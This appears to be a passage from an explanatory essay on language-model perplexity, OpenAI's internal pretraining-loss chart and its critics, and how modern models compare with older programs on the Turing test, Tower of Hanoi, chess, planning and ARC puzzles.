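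perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N )

The logarithms in the last column average 0.805. This average is the *log-perplexity*, also called the cross-entropy loss. Raising e (about 2.718) to that power gives a perplexity of 2.24, which means the program was as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among 2.24 equally likely words at every step. A program that always gave the right word a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1, the lowest possible.

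*Slept* never follows *dog* in the training data, so the counting program gives *The dog slept* a probability of zero, even though it is a good sentence. A single zero makes the perplexity infinite. Programmers deal with this by *smoothing*, which takes a little probability away from the runs of words in the training data and shares it among the rest. In the best-known method, Kneser-Ney smoothing, the program falls back on shorter runs when it lacks evidence about longer ones. It also takes into account how many different words each word follows. *Francisco* is fairly common in American newspapers, but nearly always after *San*, so the program gives it little probability after other words.

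Seeing more of the preceding words should help a program predict the next one. After *the keys to the old cabinet in the hall*, the next word may well be *are*, but a program that sees only the last four words, *cabinet in the hall*, will favour *is*. However, long runs of words rarely repeat. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 100 million different pairs and 100 billion billion different runs of five, and no training text contains more than a tiny fraction of those longer runs. For decades, programmers mostly settled for runs of three to five words.

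### The same newspaper articles, from 2012 to 2020

For years, researchers compared language models on the Penn Treebank, a collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles from 1989. The usual version has about 930,000 words for training and 82,000 for testing, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words.

*Context Dependent Recurrent Neural Network Language Model* (Mikolov and Zweig, 2012) compared a smoothed 5-gram program with a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and keeps a numerical summary of the words before it. *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization* (Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals, 2014) introduced a way to stop a larger recurrent network from memorising such a small text, and *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (Merity, Keskar and Socher, 2017) refined the training further. *Transformer-XL* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2019) then used a Transformer, which can look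 directly at any earlier word within its reach.

All of these learnt from the Treebank's training text. OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 are Transformers that learnt from vast amounts of other text, mostly web pages, and were only tested on the Treebank's newspaper articles. Radford and colleagues described GPT-2 in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), and Brown, Mann and colleagues described GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020).

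| Program | Source | Training text | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed 5-gram | Mikolov and Zweig | Treebank | 141.2 |
| Recurrent network, 2012 | Mikolov and Zweig | Treebank | 124.7 |
| Recurrent network, 2014 | Zaremba and colleagues | Treebank | 78.4 |
| Recurrent network, 2017 | Merity and colleagues | Treebank | 57.3 |
| Transformer, 2019 | Dai and colleagues | Treebank | 54.5 |
| GPT-2, 2019 | Radford and colleagues | Web pages | 35.8 |
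| GPT-3, 2020 | Brown and colleagues | Web pages, books, Wikipedia | 20.5 |

The first recurrent network barely beat the counting program. In 2012, someone could reasonably have said that neural networks added little to language prediction, as people now say about gene perturbation. By 2019, a network trained on the same million words had less than half the counting program's perplexity, and GPT-3 had about a seventh. GPT-3's result isn't a fair comparison of methods, because it was trained on far more text, which may have included copies of some of the test articles.

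Simple baseline strength, the share of a network's gain that a simpler method recovers, depends heavily here on how the gain is measured. A trivial predictor that gives all 10,000 words the same probability has a perplexity of 10,000. The 5-gram program recovers 98.8% of GPT-3's gain over that predictor when measured in perplexity, but only 69% in log-perplexity. Log-perplexity is the better guide, because nearly all of the fall in perplexity comes from first learning that some words are much more common than others, and anything learnt later barely lowers it further. GPT-3's perplexity is 20.5 and the 5-gram program's is 141.2, which means that on a typical ten-word stretch of the test articles, GPT-3 gave the actual words about 240 million times the probability that the 5-gram program did.

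### More text for the counting program

Counting still did much worse than neural networks when both had far more training text than the Treebank's million words. The One Billion Word benchmark, which Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013, has about 800 million words of news for training. A smoothed 5-gram program scored 67.6 on it, the recurrent network in *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues, 2016) scored 30.0, and a Transformer from Dai and colleagues scored 21.8. All three programs had the same training text, but their scores aren't comparable with those on the Treebank, because the texts and vocabularies differ.

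The largest attempt to revive word counting is *Infini-gram* (2024), by Liu, Min and colleagues. They indexed up to five trillion *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and removed the limit on how long a run of words the program can match. A table of counts for every possible length would be impractically large, so the program stores the text itself and a list of every position in it, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. It can then find any phrase within milliseconds, much as a reader finds a word in a dictionary. To make a prediction, it drops words from the front of the text so far until the remainder occurs somewhere in the collection, then looks at what came next there.

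The program's top guess was the correct next token 47% of the time. That is surprisingly good for a method with no understanding of grammar, and is partly because people often repeat licences, quotations, addresses and standard phrases. But the method has no usable perplexity of its own, because it often finds a single match and gives every other continuation a probability of zero. Liu, Min and colleagues therefore blended its predictions with those of neural networks, and the blend had a lower perplexity than the networks alone. Evidently, the index contained some exact wording that the networks had not stored.

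When the researchers used the blend to write text, it sometimes copied in irrelevant words and went off topic, so they did not consider it ready to replace a network. It is also debatable whether *Infini-gram* is a simple program, since its rule takes only a few sentences to state but needs trillions of tokens to work.

### How people do at the same task

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, tested how well people predict text in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). He asked someone to guess the next letter of an unfamiliar passage until they got it right. When they could see the previous 100 letters, their first guess was correct 80 times out of 100. From the number of guesses each letter took, Shannon estimated that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 *bits* of information per letter. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, so a reader who knows English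 well is, on average, about as uncertain of the next letter as of a coin toss.

In 1992, *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English*, by Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues, reported 1.75 bits per character for a smoothed 3-gram program. In 2022, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, reported 0.667 bits per byte on web pages for Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model. A byte is about one character of English. The counting program's figure is well above Shannon's human range, and Chinchilla's is near the bottom of it. The three tests used different texts, and Shannon's alphabet had no punctuation, so these figures only suggest that Chinchilla predicted better than a person.

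In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues compared people with models in two experiments, one measuring how often the top guess was right and the other measuring perplexity. People did consistently worse in both, even against one of the smallest versions of GPT-3.

### OpenAI's record of its own models

After GPT-3, scores on shared public texts became less useful, partly because models trained on most of the internet may have already seen those texts. OpenAI kept a private record instead. In November 2026, it published part of that record in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He wants companies to agree on levels of perplexity that they will not go below until they can monitor their models better.

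The test text comes from OpenAI's own program code. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* explains that OpenAI uses this code because it is deliberately kept out of the training data, so a model can't have memorised it. The scores are for *base models*, which have been pretrained but not trained further.

GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on this text, and GPT-4 about 0.91. By 2026 OpenAI's models had gone below 0.8. Converting these numbers to perplexities depends on which logarithm OpenAI used. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes the chart's unit as the average negative natural logarithm per token, the same quantity as the 0.805 in the dog and cat example. If that is right, the perplexities are about 2.69 for GPT-3.5, 2.48 for GPT-4 and less than 2.23 for the latest models.

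These values don't belong in the Treebank series, because log-perplexities are comparable only on the same text. Program code is far easier to predict than a newspaper because it is full of brackets, repeated names and standard phrases. These values are also per token, while the Treebank values are per word. The toy program that had read three sentences scored 0.805 on its own test, almost the same as OpenAI's models of 2026, although it is much worse at predicting text in general.

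OpenAI links each level to what the models could do. GPT-3.5 could converse fluently. GPT-4 could make good use of *chain of thought*, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The company reports new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics at scores below 0.8. It drew these links afterwards, and it admits that nobody could have known in advance which ability would appear at which score. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted this. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki expects further abilities at scores between 0.68 and 0.7 but does not know what they will be.

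### A long flat stretch and a steep fall

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Log-perplexity falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. This means perplexity falls by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second. An improvement as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would take more than three and a half years at the earlier rate and about six months at the later one.

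The steep line is based on a handful of models from a period of about nine months, so its exact slope is uncertain. It also can't continue for long, because a log-perplexity just under 0.8 that fell by 0.156 every year would reach zero in about five years. Zero would mean predicting every token of other people's code with certainty.

The earlier line is misleading too, because much of the fall before 2026 came at the start, between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which appeared within months of each other. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have nearly the same score. The claim in 2025 that pretraining at OpenAI had stalled was therefore close to the truth for most of the models it had released. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a much larger model from early 2025, which scored about as well as GPT-5.5 did a year later. Raschka takes the chart as support for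 the view, which he already held in 2025, that pretraining was not reaching a plateau. GPT-4.5 is evidence for this view, since a bigger effort still brought an improvement, but the models released over the next year are not, because OpenAI went back to weaker base models.

In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) gives a mundane explanation for the sudden change. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years while its research continued. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the base model of about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the accumulated improvements and then used the larger computers it had acquired, that would produce the flat stretch and steep fall in the chart. gw thinks METR should have included this as the baseline for judging other explanations.

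OpenAI's own account is similar. In a footnote that Free Press Journal reports, it attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to AI doing some of the research. If both accounts are right, part of the steep fall came from clearing a backlog, which can happen only once. The average over the whole period may then be a better guide to the future than the seven-fold speed-up. The flat years are no guide to the future either, because they resulted partly from a failure that OpenAI has since fixed.

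### Can the chart be trusted?

The choice of tokens affects the score. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, and the logarithms for the whole file add up to 900 for each. A model that cuts the file into 1,000 tokens averages 0.90, while one that cuts it into 900 longer tokens averages 1.00. OpenAI roughly doubled its vocabulary of tokens with GPT-4o in 2024, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. A larger vocabulary tends to produce longer tokens, so without a correction the later models would look worse than they are. This could have hidden some progress between 2023 and 2025, but it could have produced the steep fall in 2026 only if OpenAI had later switched to shorter tokens. Reporting the score per character would avoid the problem.

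OpenAI also admits that the amount of test data is small. This is less of a problem because OpenAI tested every model on the same text, so a file that happens to be hard raises all the scores. A more serious problem is that OpenAI has watched this one score for years. If its engineers keep whatever changes lower the score, some of those changes will help only on this particular code, even though no model has trained on it.

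Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI trends, worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible. The mixture of training data, which companies adjust constantly, could be one cause. A model that trains on more code will predict code better, without necessarily predicting anything else better. OpenAI concedes that code is a poor guide to the general ability of its oldest models, and *A Benchmark for Evaluating Language Model Fit* (2023) argues for measuring perplexity on many kinds of text for a similar reason. A similar fall on novels, court judgments and news reports would largely remove this worry.

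Other companies use other test texts and tokens. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, considers different companies' scores not directly comparable. But Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's text. The model scored 0.819, close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to a Japanese news report, HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開*. Scores from different companies therefore seem comparable if the companies use the same test text and count tokens the same way.

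Pachocki himself lists further weaknesses, which Mint's *Explained* sets out. One is that nobody knows the floor, the lowest loss a model could reach. Programmers choose some names and comments arbitrarily, so no model can predict them with certainty. Going from 0.91 to 0.80 would have removed 35% of the avoidable loss if the floor were 0.6, but only 12% if it were zero. Pachocki expects progress to look slower near the floor while each small gain brings a larger leap in ability. He may be right, but this makes the measure poor at detecting stalls, because the curve would look the same whether it flattened because loss was near the floor or because researchers had run out of ideas.

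The measure also doesn't reflect what a model learns after pretraining. Chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't lower perplexity, though it lets a model do much more. GPT-5.2 predicted OpenAI's code about as well as GPT-4 did but could solve far harder problems, because OpenAI had trained it to reason. So a flat line on this chart doesn't establish that AI as a whole has stalled, and the levels that OpenAI ties to particular abilities can't be the only cause of those abilities.

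A low perplexity doesn't guarantee correct answers either, as PYMNTS reports from researchers at Google DeepMind. For example, one program predicting ten words might give the right word a probability of 0.9 nine times and 0.0001 once. Its top guess is right nine times out of ten, and its perplexity is 2.76. A second program might always give the right word 0.45 and some wrong word 0.5. Its top guess is never right, yet its perplexity is 2.22, which is better. Real models seldom show such a mismatch, and large differences in perplexity are still useful, but a small improvement may reflect better-judged confidence rather than more knowledge.

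### "It only predicts the next word"

Language models and the 5-gram program both predict the next word, and so does a program that has counted word pairs in three sentences. Critics often say that a language model only predicts the next word, as though this settled how much it can do. The phrase describes only the task, so it can't explain the difference between those simple programs and a network that predicts unfamiliar text better than people do.

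An average over all words can hide large gains on the few that need knowledge or reasoning. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Measuring artificial intelligence on human benchmarks*, gives the example of a sentence about a rainy day in Nairobi, "the capital of" some country. To predict the next word reliably, a program must have stored which country Nairobi is in. But training gives such words no special weight, so *Kenya* after *of* counts no more than *capital* after *the*. If one token in a hundred requires a calculation, and a model raises its probability for those tokens from 1% to 90%, its log-perplexity falls by only 0.045. That is still twice what OpenAI's models gained in a typical year before 2026.

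There is also a mathematical argument that better prediction can take a program as far as writing like a human. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) explains why a program with lower log-perplexity lasts longer in a Turing test. An ideal judge would know exactly how probable every human continuation is. Each word the machine writes gives this judge some evidence, and the average amount grows with the gap between the machine's probabilities and the human ones. If the gap is 0.1 per word, the judge needs about 30 words to reach odds of twenty to one, and if it is 0.01, about 300. A program with no gap would write exactly as people do, including when they write proofs.

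Reaching that point through prediction alone may be impossibly expensive. Liu estimated that a model that could write human-like scientific papers this way would cost about 200 years of the world's economic output if the relation between compute and loss stayed the same. The estimate leaves out improvements in method, and companies have since made much of their progress by training models further after pretraining.

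The critics still have a point, because a system can be good at predicting text without being intelligent. A small version of GPT-3 beat people at guessing the next token, but those people could reason, plan and check facts much better than it could. A model that learns from human writing also learns to predict common mistakes, since a popular falsehood may be the most likely continuation. A counting program fails in the way Deutsch's calendar example describes. After thousands of calendars on which the year begins with 19, it gives 20 almost no probability. A network that has also read about arithmetic and the coming century can do better, but Deutsch would presumably reply that people wrote the explanations it learnt from.

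The phrase is also an outdated description of how companies train their models. In pretraining, a model's score depends on how well it predicts text that somebody wrote. In the later training that produces reasoning models, the model tries many solutions to a problem, and a program checks whether the answer is correct or the code runs. The model still produces its answer one token at a time, but this training favours tokens that lead to a correct result, even where a person would probably have written something else.

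## How do today's models fare on tasks that old programs can do?

A language model can predict text far better than a counting program and still lose to an old program at another task. In 2025 people reported chatbots losing at chess to a 1970s games console and failing at a puzzle sold as a children's toy. Reports like these are the main evidence for the lost-skills claim, which is that modern systems fail at things old programs can do. Researchers have compared language models with older methods on conversation, puzzles, chess, planning and pattern games. In most of these comparisons the models did worse at first but have since matched or beaten the older methods, though sometimes only with help from people or from a program the models wrote.

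### ELIZA and the Turing test

Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, explained how his chatbot works in a few pages. The program looks up each word of a typed sentence in a list of keywords. Every keyword comes with templates for taking the sentence apart and templates for building a reply. One pair looks like this:

(0 YOU 0 ME) → (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU)

Each 0 stands for any number of words. The first template splits "It seems that you hate me" into four parts, and the third is *hate*. The second template puts that third part into a stock phrase, so the program prints "What makes you think I hate you". A similar rule turns *I am* plus anything into *How long have you been* plus the same thing. This gives a sensible reply to "I am very unhappy these days", but the rule would treat "I am a bicycle" the same way. If the program finds no keyword, it prints a remark that fits any input or returns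 to something the user typed earlier.

Weizenbaum made ELIZA play a psychotherapist because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world without arousing suspicion. If a patient mentions a boat trip and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum also expected readers who understood the program to think "I could have written that" and stop considering it intelligent, which is an early description of the AI effect.

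ELIZA has since become a baseline for Turing tests. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) let visitors to a website chat for up to five minutes with either a hidden person or a program, then asked them which it was. The visitors took ELIZA for a person in 22% of its chats, and the best version of GPT-3.5 in 20%.

ELIZA, a program from 1966, effectively tied with that version of GPT-3.5. ELIZA played 171 games and GPT-3.5 only 79, so chance could easily produce ELIZA's lead of two percentage points. Jones and Bergen suggested several reasons why ELIZA did so well: it lacked the wordy helpfulness that people had come to expect from chatbots, it committed itself to so little that it made no factual mistakes, and some judges thought it was too bad to be a current AI.

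Jones and Bergen ran the next study, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), with better controls. They recruited 500 participants, assigned them to groups at random and had each play a single round. GPT-3.5 passed as a person half the time, up from 14% in 2023 with nearly the same instructions, so its result depended heavily on who the judges were and how the researchers ran the test.

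In their third study, first released in 2025, the researchers used Turing's original format, in which the judge talks to a person and a machine side by side and has to pick the person. The table gives the share of games in which judges took each kind of partner for the human, including results from *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026).

| Test | ELIZA | Language models | People |
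|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, one partner | 22% | GPT-3.5 at best 20%, GPT-4 at best 50% | 66% |
| 2024, one partner | 22% | GPT-3.5 50%, GPT-4 54% | 67% |
| 2026, two partners side by side | 23% | GPT-4o 21%, GPT-4.5 36%, GPT-4.5 with a persona 73% | the remainder of each pair |

In the last test, in 2025, judges took GPT-4.5, rather than the real person, to be the human nearly three times out of four when it was told to act as an introverted young person who uses slang. With only a minimal instruction to pass as human, neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o did significantly better than ELIZA, a sixty-year-old program.

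This is probably because companies train chatbots to sound like helpful assistants, which reveals that they aren't human. The models could imitate a person well, but only after a researcher described which person to imitate. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models may be less able to work out for themselves what would make them seem human.

A later experiment in Finland casts some doubt on that. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the game that the human players received and had it write its own role instructions. They predicted that Finnish judges would identify the machine. Of 36 judges, 17 correctly identified the person, 16 mistook the machine for the person and 3 were undecided. With so few judges, the study could have missed a moderate ability to tell the two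 apart, but the model did not need a persona written by an expert to fool many of them.

The Turing test measures imitation more than intelligence. Judges made small talk in 61% of the side-by-side games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Passing in text also does not mean passing in speech, at least for the systems in *Human or Machine?* (2026), where judges accepted human speakers of English as human 87% of the time and no machine more than 38% of the time.

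### The Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Programming courses use it because the solution is so short:

```
move(n, start, goal, spare):
    if n > 0:
        move(n − 1, start, spare, goal)
        print "disk n from start to goal"
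        move(n − 1, spare, goal, start)
```

To move three disks, the program moves the top two out of the way, then moves the largest, then puts the other two back on top of it. It uses the same method to move the two smaller disks. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Three disks take 7, ten take 1,023 and fifteen take 32,767.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) used this puzzle and three others to test reasoning models, which rely on chain of thought. Each puzzle could be made harder without changing its rules. They gave models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 25 attempts at each size and checked every move with a simulator. Ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better on small puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Both kinds failed completely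 on large puzzles, and giving the models the algorithm didn't help. As the puzzles neared the size where the reasoning models failed completely, those models also began to write less reasoning.

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of deep learning, considered the study nearly decisive evidence against today's models. He pointed out that Herbert Simon had solved the puzzle with a program in 1957 and that first-year students solve it routinely. He argued that an expensive modern system that can't do the same is unlikely to lead to general intelligence.

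Critics of the study replied that some of the tests were impossible. Each model could use about 64,000 tokens, which is less than two tokens per move for fifteen disks, so no model could write out that answer, however well it understood the puzzle. Another of the four puzzles involves ferrying pairs of people across a river. With a boat that holds three, it has no solution for six or more pairs, so failing to solve it at those sizes doesn't show a weakness in the model.

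These objections are correct for the cases they cover, but they don't explain the failures on smaller puzzles. If a move takes ten tokens to write, the budget is large enough for the 4,095 moves that twelve disks require. DeepSeek-R1 failed at eight or nine disks, which take 255 and 511 moves. Shojaee and colleagues also note that the models cut back their reasoning while well below the length limit.

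A small error rate can explain much of the collapse. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others. It would solve the puzzle without a mistake in 77% of attempts with eight disks, 36% with ten and 2% with twelve. On a graph, this would look like a sudden loss of reasoning, even though the model's ability at each step had not changed. A small error rate would also explain why supplying the algorithm didn't help, since the model's difficulty would be in carrying out the steps rather than finding them. It doesn't explain why the models wrote less as the puzzle grew.

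*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested this distinction by asking similar models for a program instead of a list of moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and others wrote a correct function for fifteen disks with very high accuracy, using under 5,000 tokens. The test was preliminary, and the models may have remembered the function, since it appears in many textbooks. But it shows that these models could write the old program even when they could not reliably list the moves themselves.

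### Chess

In June 2025 Robert Caruso, an engineer at the software company Citrix, reported that ChatGPT had lost badly to the beginner level of *Video Chess*, a 1979 game for the Atari 2600 console. By his account, ChatGPT mixed up pieces and kept losing track of where they were. Microsoft's Copilot lost in much the same way the following month.

The Atari had 128 bytes of working memory, enough for about two lines of text. It could still play chess because a programmer had supplied all the knowledge it needed, including how each piece moves and a rule for judging positions. The cartridge tries out moves and the opponent's replies, then picks the move with the best outcome. It keeps the whole position in memory, so it can't lose track of a rook. A chatbot without tools has only the text of the game so far and must work out the position from it before every move.

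One informal game against each chatbot says little about how strong they were. Chess players use Elo ratings, in which the gap between two ratings predicts the result. For a gap of d points, the stronger player's expected share of the points is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

*LLM CHESS* (2025) rated language models by having them play chess against an engine with adjustable skill. Only o3 scored above 611, the average player's rating on chess.com. That average includes tens of millions of casual players, so most of the models were very weak, and the Atari results were probably not flukes.

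Not all language models are this bad at chess. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) estimates a rating of about 1750 for a 2023 version of GPT-3.5, and a language model that the same researchers trained on chess games reached about 2630, which is grandmaster level. The ratings come from different opponents and test conditions, so they are only roughly comparable. But they suggest that some newer chatbots played worse than an older model. That would be a real loss of skill, though few companies were trying to preserve it.

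The newer models improved quickly. In *Game Arena* (2026), ten frontier models played one another. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first with a rating of 1325, and xAI's Grok 4 had 773. Those ratings are relative to the other models, so they don't show how either would do against an engine. The models differed mainly after the opening, when players can no longer rely on well-known moves and have to work out new positions.

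*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) gives a more useful comparison, because every model played 32 games against eight chess engines of known strength. Queen, a language model trained specifically for chess, reached a Lichess rating of 2697. Its expected scores were 97.4% against OpenAI's Sol and 94.6% against Google's Gemini, which imply Elo ratings of about 2070 for Sol and 2200 for Gemini. Those are strong amateur ratings, and a player at that level should have little trouble beating a 1979 chess cartridge on its beginner setting.

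The best engines are still ahead, since even Queen is weaker than Leela, the engine whose known strength the researchers used to set the scale. But Leela is a neural network, so it would be odd to credit its lead to simple programs. For chess, the evidence supports the lost-skills claim for ordinary chatbots in 2025, but not for the frontier models of autumn 2026.

### Planning

Many practical problems, unlike chess, have no opponent and only require finding a series of actions that leads from one situation to another. A standard example is Blocks World, where a robot arm has to rearrange stacks of blocks and can lift only the top block of each stack. Programs called *classical planners* solve such problems from a formal description that lists what must be true before each action and what changes afterwards. For example, the arm can pick up a block only if nothing is on top of it, and afterwards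 the arm is no longer empty.

A planner that tried every possible series of actions would soon run into the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill described in 1973. Modern planners avoid most of the search by estimating how far each situation is from the goal. They came from decades of research, and are simple only in the sense that people wrote all their rules. Their great advantage is that every plan they return is correct if the description of the problem is correct.

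Language models started far behind conventional planning programs. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), the study that led to the benchmark PlanBench, found that GPT-3 and another large model planned very poorly even in settings where people easily come up with a plan. A conventional planner could quickly repair the faulty plans, so the plans had some value as first drafts. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) compared nine language models with Fast Downward, a widely used planner, and concluded that none of the models planned robustly.

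The conclusion soon changed. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp created 360 new tasks based on the latest international planning competition, so the models could not have seen the answers during training. A validation program checked every plan. In the updated version of the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks and the best classical planner solved 234. GPT-5 did about as well as the planners.

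A lead of 11 tasks in 360 is small, and a different selection might put either side ahead. It matters more that a general model roughly matched specialised programs on the kind of problems they were built for, less than three years after models had failed at stacking a few blocks. The model still left 115 tasks unsolved, and unlike the planners it can return a plan that doesn't work, so users need a way to check its answers.

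Corrêa and colleagues also repeated the test after replacing every meaningful name in the descriptions, such as *pick up*, with a meaningless label. This doesn't affect a planner, which uses only the stated conditions and effects of each action. The language models did worse without the names, which shows that their earlier results depended partly on background knowledge about the objects. But Gemini 3.1 Pro was still competitive with the strongest planners, so background knowledge accounts for only part of its success.

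### The ARC puzzles

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet designed in 2019 to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The second grid in each pair follows from the first by some rule, such as filling every closed shape with blue, and the solver has to apply the same rule to a new grid.

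A program can try to solve these puzzles by brute force. The programmer lists small operations on grids, such as rotating, cropping or recolouring, and the program tries every combination until one turns the first grid in each example pair into the second. With 100 operations, there are 100 million chains of four, which a computer can check, but ten million billion chains of eight, which are far too many. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), a report from the foundation that runs the ARC contests, notes that basic search of this kind could have reached 49% in 2020. The best entry in 2024 scored 55.5%, only 6.5 percentage points higher.

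Early progress on ARC was poor, and the simple program nearly matched the best learned systems. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that frontier models have since come close to human scores on the first version, though they needed far more effort than people do and did much worse on later versions.

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the grids with small video games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people can solve all of the games. A system's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with a person. According to The Decoder, a system earns no bonus for using fewer actions than a person, and later levels count for more.

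Before the release, ARC Prize held a month-long contest in the summer of 2025 with three public games for practice and three hidden ones for scoring. The winner, StochasticGoose, scored 12.58%. It used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the screen, and tried those first. The runner-up recorded every screen it had seen and which actions led from one to another, and scored 6.71%. Neither system was a language model, and both got through levels mostly by trying many actions until something worked.

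When ARC Prize released the full benchmark in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%. StochasticGoose's score was twenty-five times higher, but it came from a contest that used only a few early games, so the two scores are not directly comparable. Still, frontier models that could pass university examinations scored close to zero on games that an untrained person finds easy.

ARC Prize's later tests show how quickly that changed:

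| Date | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, provider's harness | 99.9% |

The last two rows show the same model on the same day with different harnesses. A *harness* is the software around a model during a test, which determines what tools it has, what it can remember and how many attempts it gets. ARC Prize uses its standard harness for every company's model, so the 62.7% score from that harness is the one to compare with other models' scores. The other harness includes features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps from a long session. A long game produces more text than a model can easily handle, and a model that loses its notes on the controls has to work out again what they do.

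The best score under comparable conditions therefore rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months. The score of 99.9% shows what Astra can do with software suited to it, which may be what a customer cares about, but it doesn't show how much of the result is due to the model rather than the software.

### Who found the solution?

In each of these contests, someone had already solved the problem and written the solution into the old program, an advantage that its score doesn't show. The five lines for the Tower of Hanoi contain the whole method for solving the puzzle, and Weizenbaum chose the therapist's role because it hides the program's ignorance. The brute-force ARC program works only if the programmer has guessed which operations the puzzles use. A language model gets the problem without this preparation and has to find a method, then carry it out.

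This explains how a system can be much more capable overall and still lose to a program of a few lines. It also limits what such a loss can show about overall ability. *Video Chess* can't plan a robot's movements or hold a conversation, and replacing a frontier model with old programs would take a different program for every task and a person to choose between them.

The distinction is harder to draw when the model writes the program itself. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes a harness that tells a model to do this in the ARC games. The model writes a small program that predicts what each action will do, and corrects it when the predictions are wrong. Once the predictions are reliable, the model uses them to search for a winning series of actions, much as the Atari searched through chess moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the 25 public games by itself and 85.1% in this harness. ARC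 Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a similar system with a self-reported 100% on the public games. Anyone can access those games, so neither figure is comparable with scores on the hidden ones.

The model deserves credit for these programs, even though an ordinary search did the final step, because nobody had told it the rules of each game and discovering them was the difficult part. But some of the credit belongs to the people who wrote the harness, since they had the idea of building a model of the game and testing it against the record. ARC Prize keeps custom harnesses off its official leaderboard for this reason. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with a hand-built harness on one game that was known in advance, while its official score at the time was 0.50%.

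Whether a model should get credit for solving the Tower of Hanoi by writing a program depends on the purpose of the test. If someone just needs the list of moves, a program that prints it is good enough, and a person facing 32,767 moves would be wise to write one too. But if the test is meant to show whether the model can follow a long procedure without a slip, the program doesn't count, because the model no longer has to follow the procedure itself.

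That ability matters outside puzzles because much ordinary work consists of long series of easy steps, such as copying figures from hundreds of invoices, and a short program can't always do it instead. An error rate of one in a thousand is excellent for a single question, but in a job with a thousand steps it means one mistake on average.

Failures on easy cases also make it harder to know when to trust a system. An employer who sees an accountant handle a complicated merger can safely assume that the accountant can add. The same inference is risky with a language model. In the chess results, a model that explained openings fluently could still lose track of a rook. Old programs rarely cause this problem. Their abilities are narrow, but their limits are easy to state, and they repeat a mistake every time until somebody corrects it. A language model may get a task right one day and wrong the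 next, so one successful test is weak evidence that it will succeed again.

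## What does a benchmark score show, and when does it mislead?

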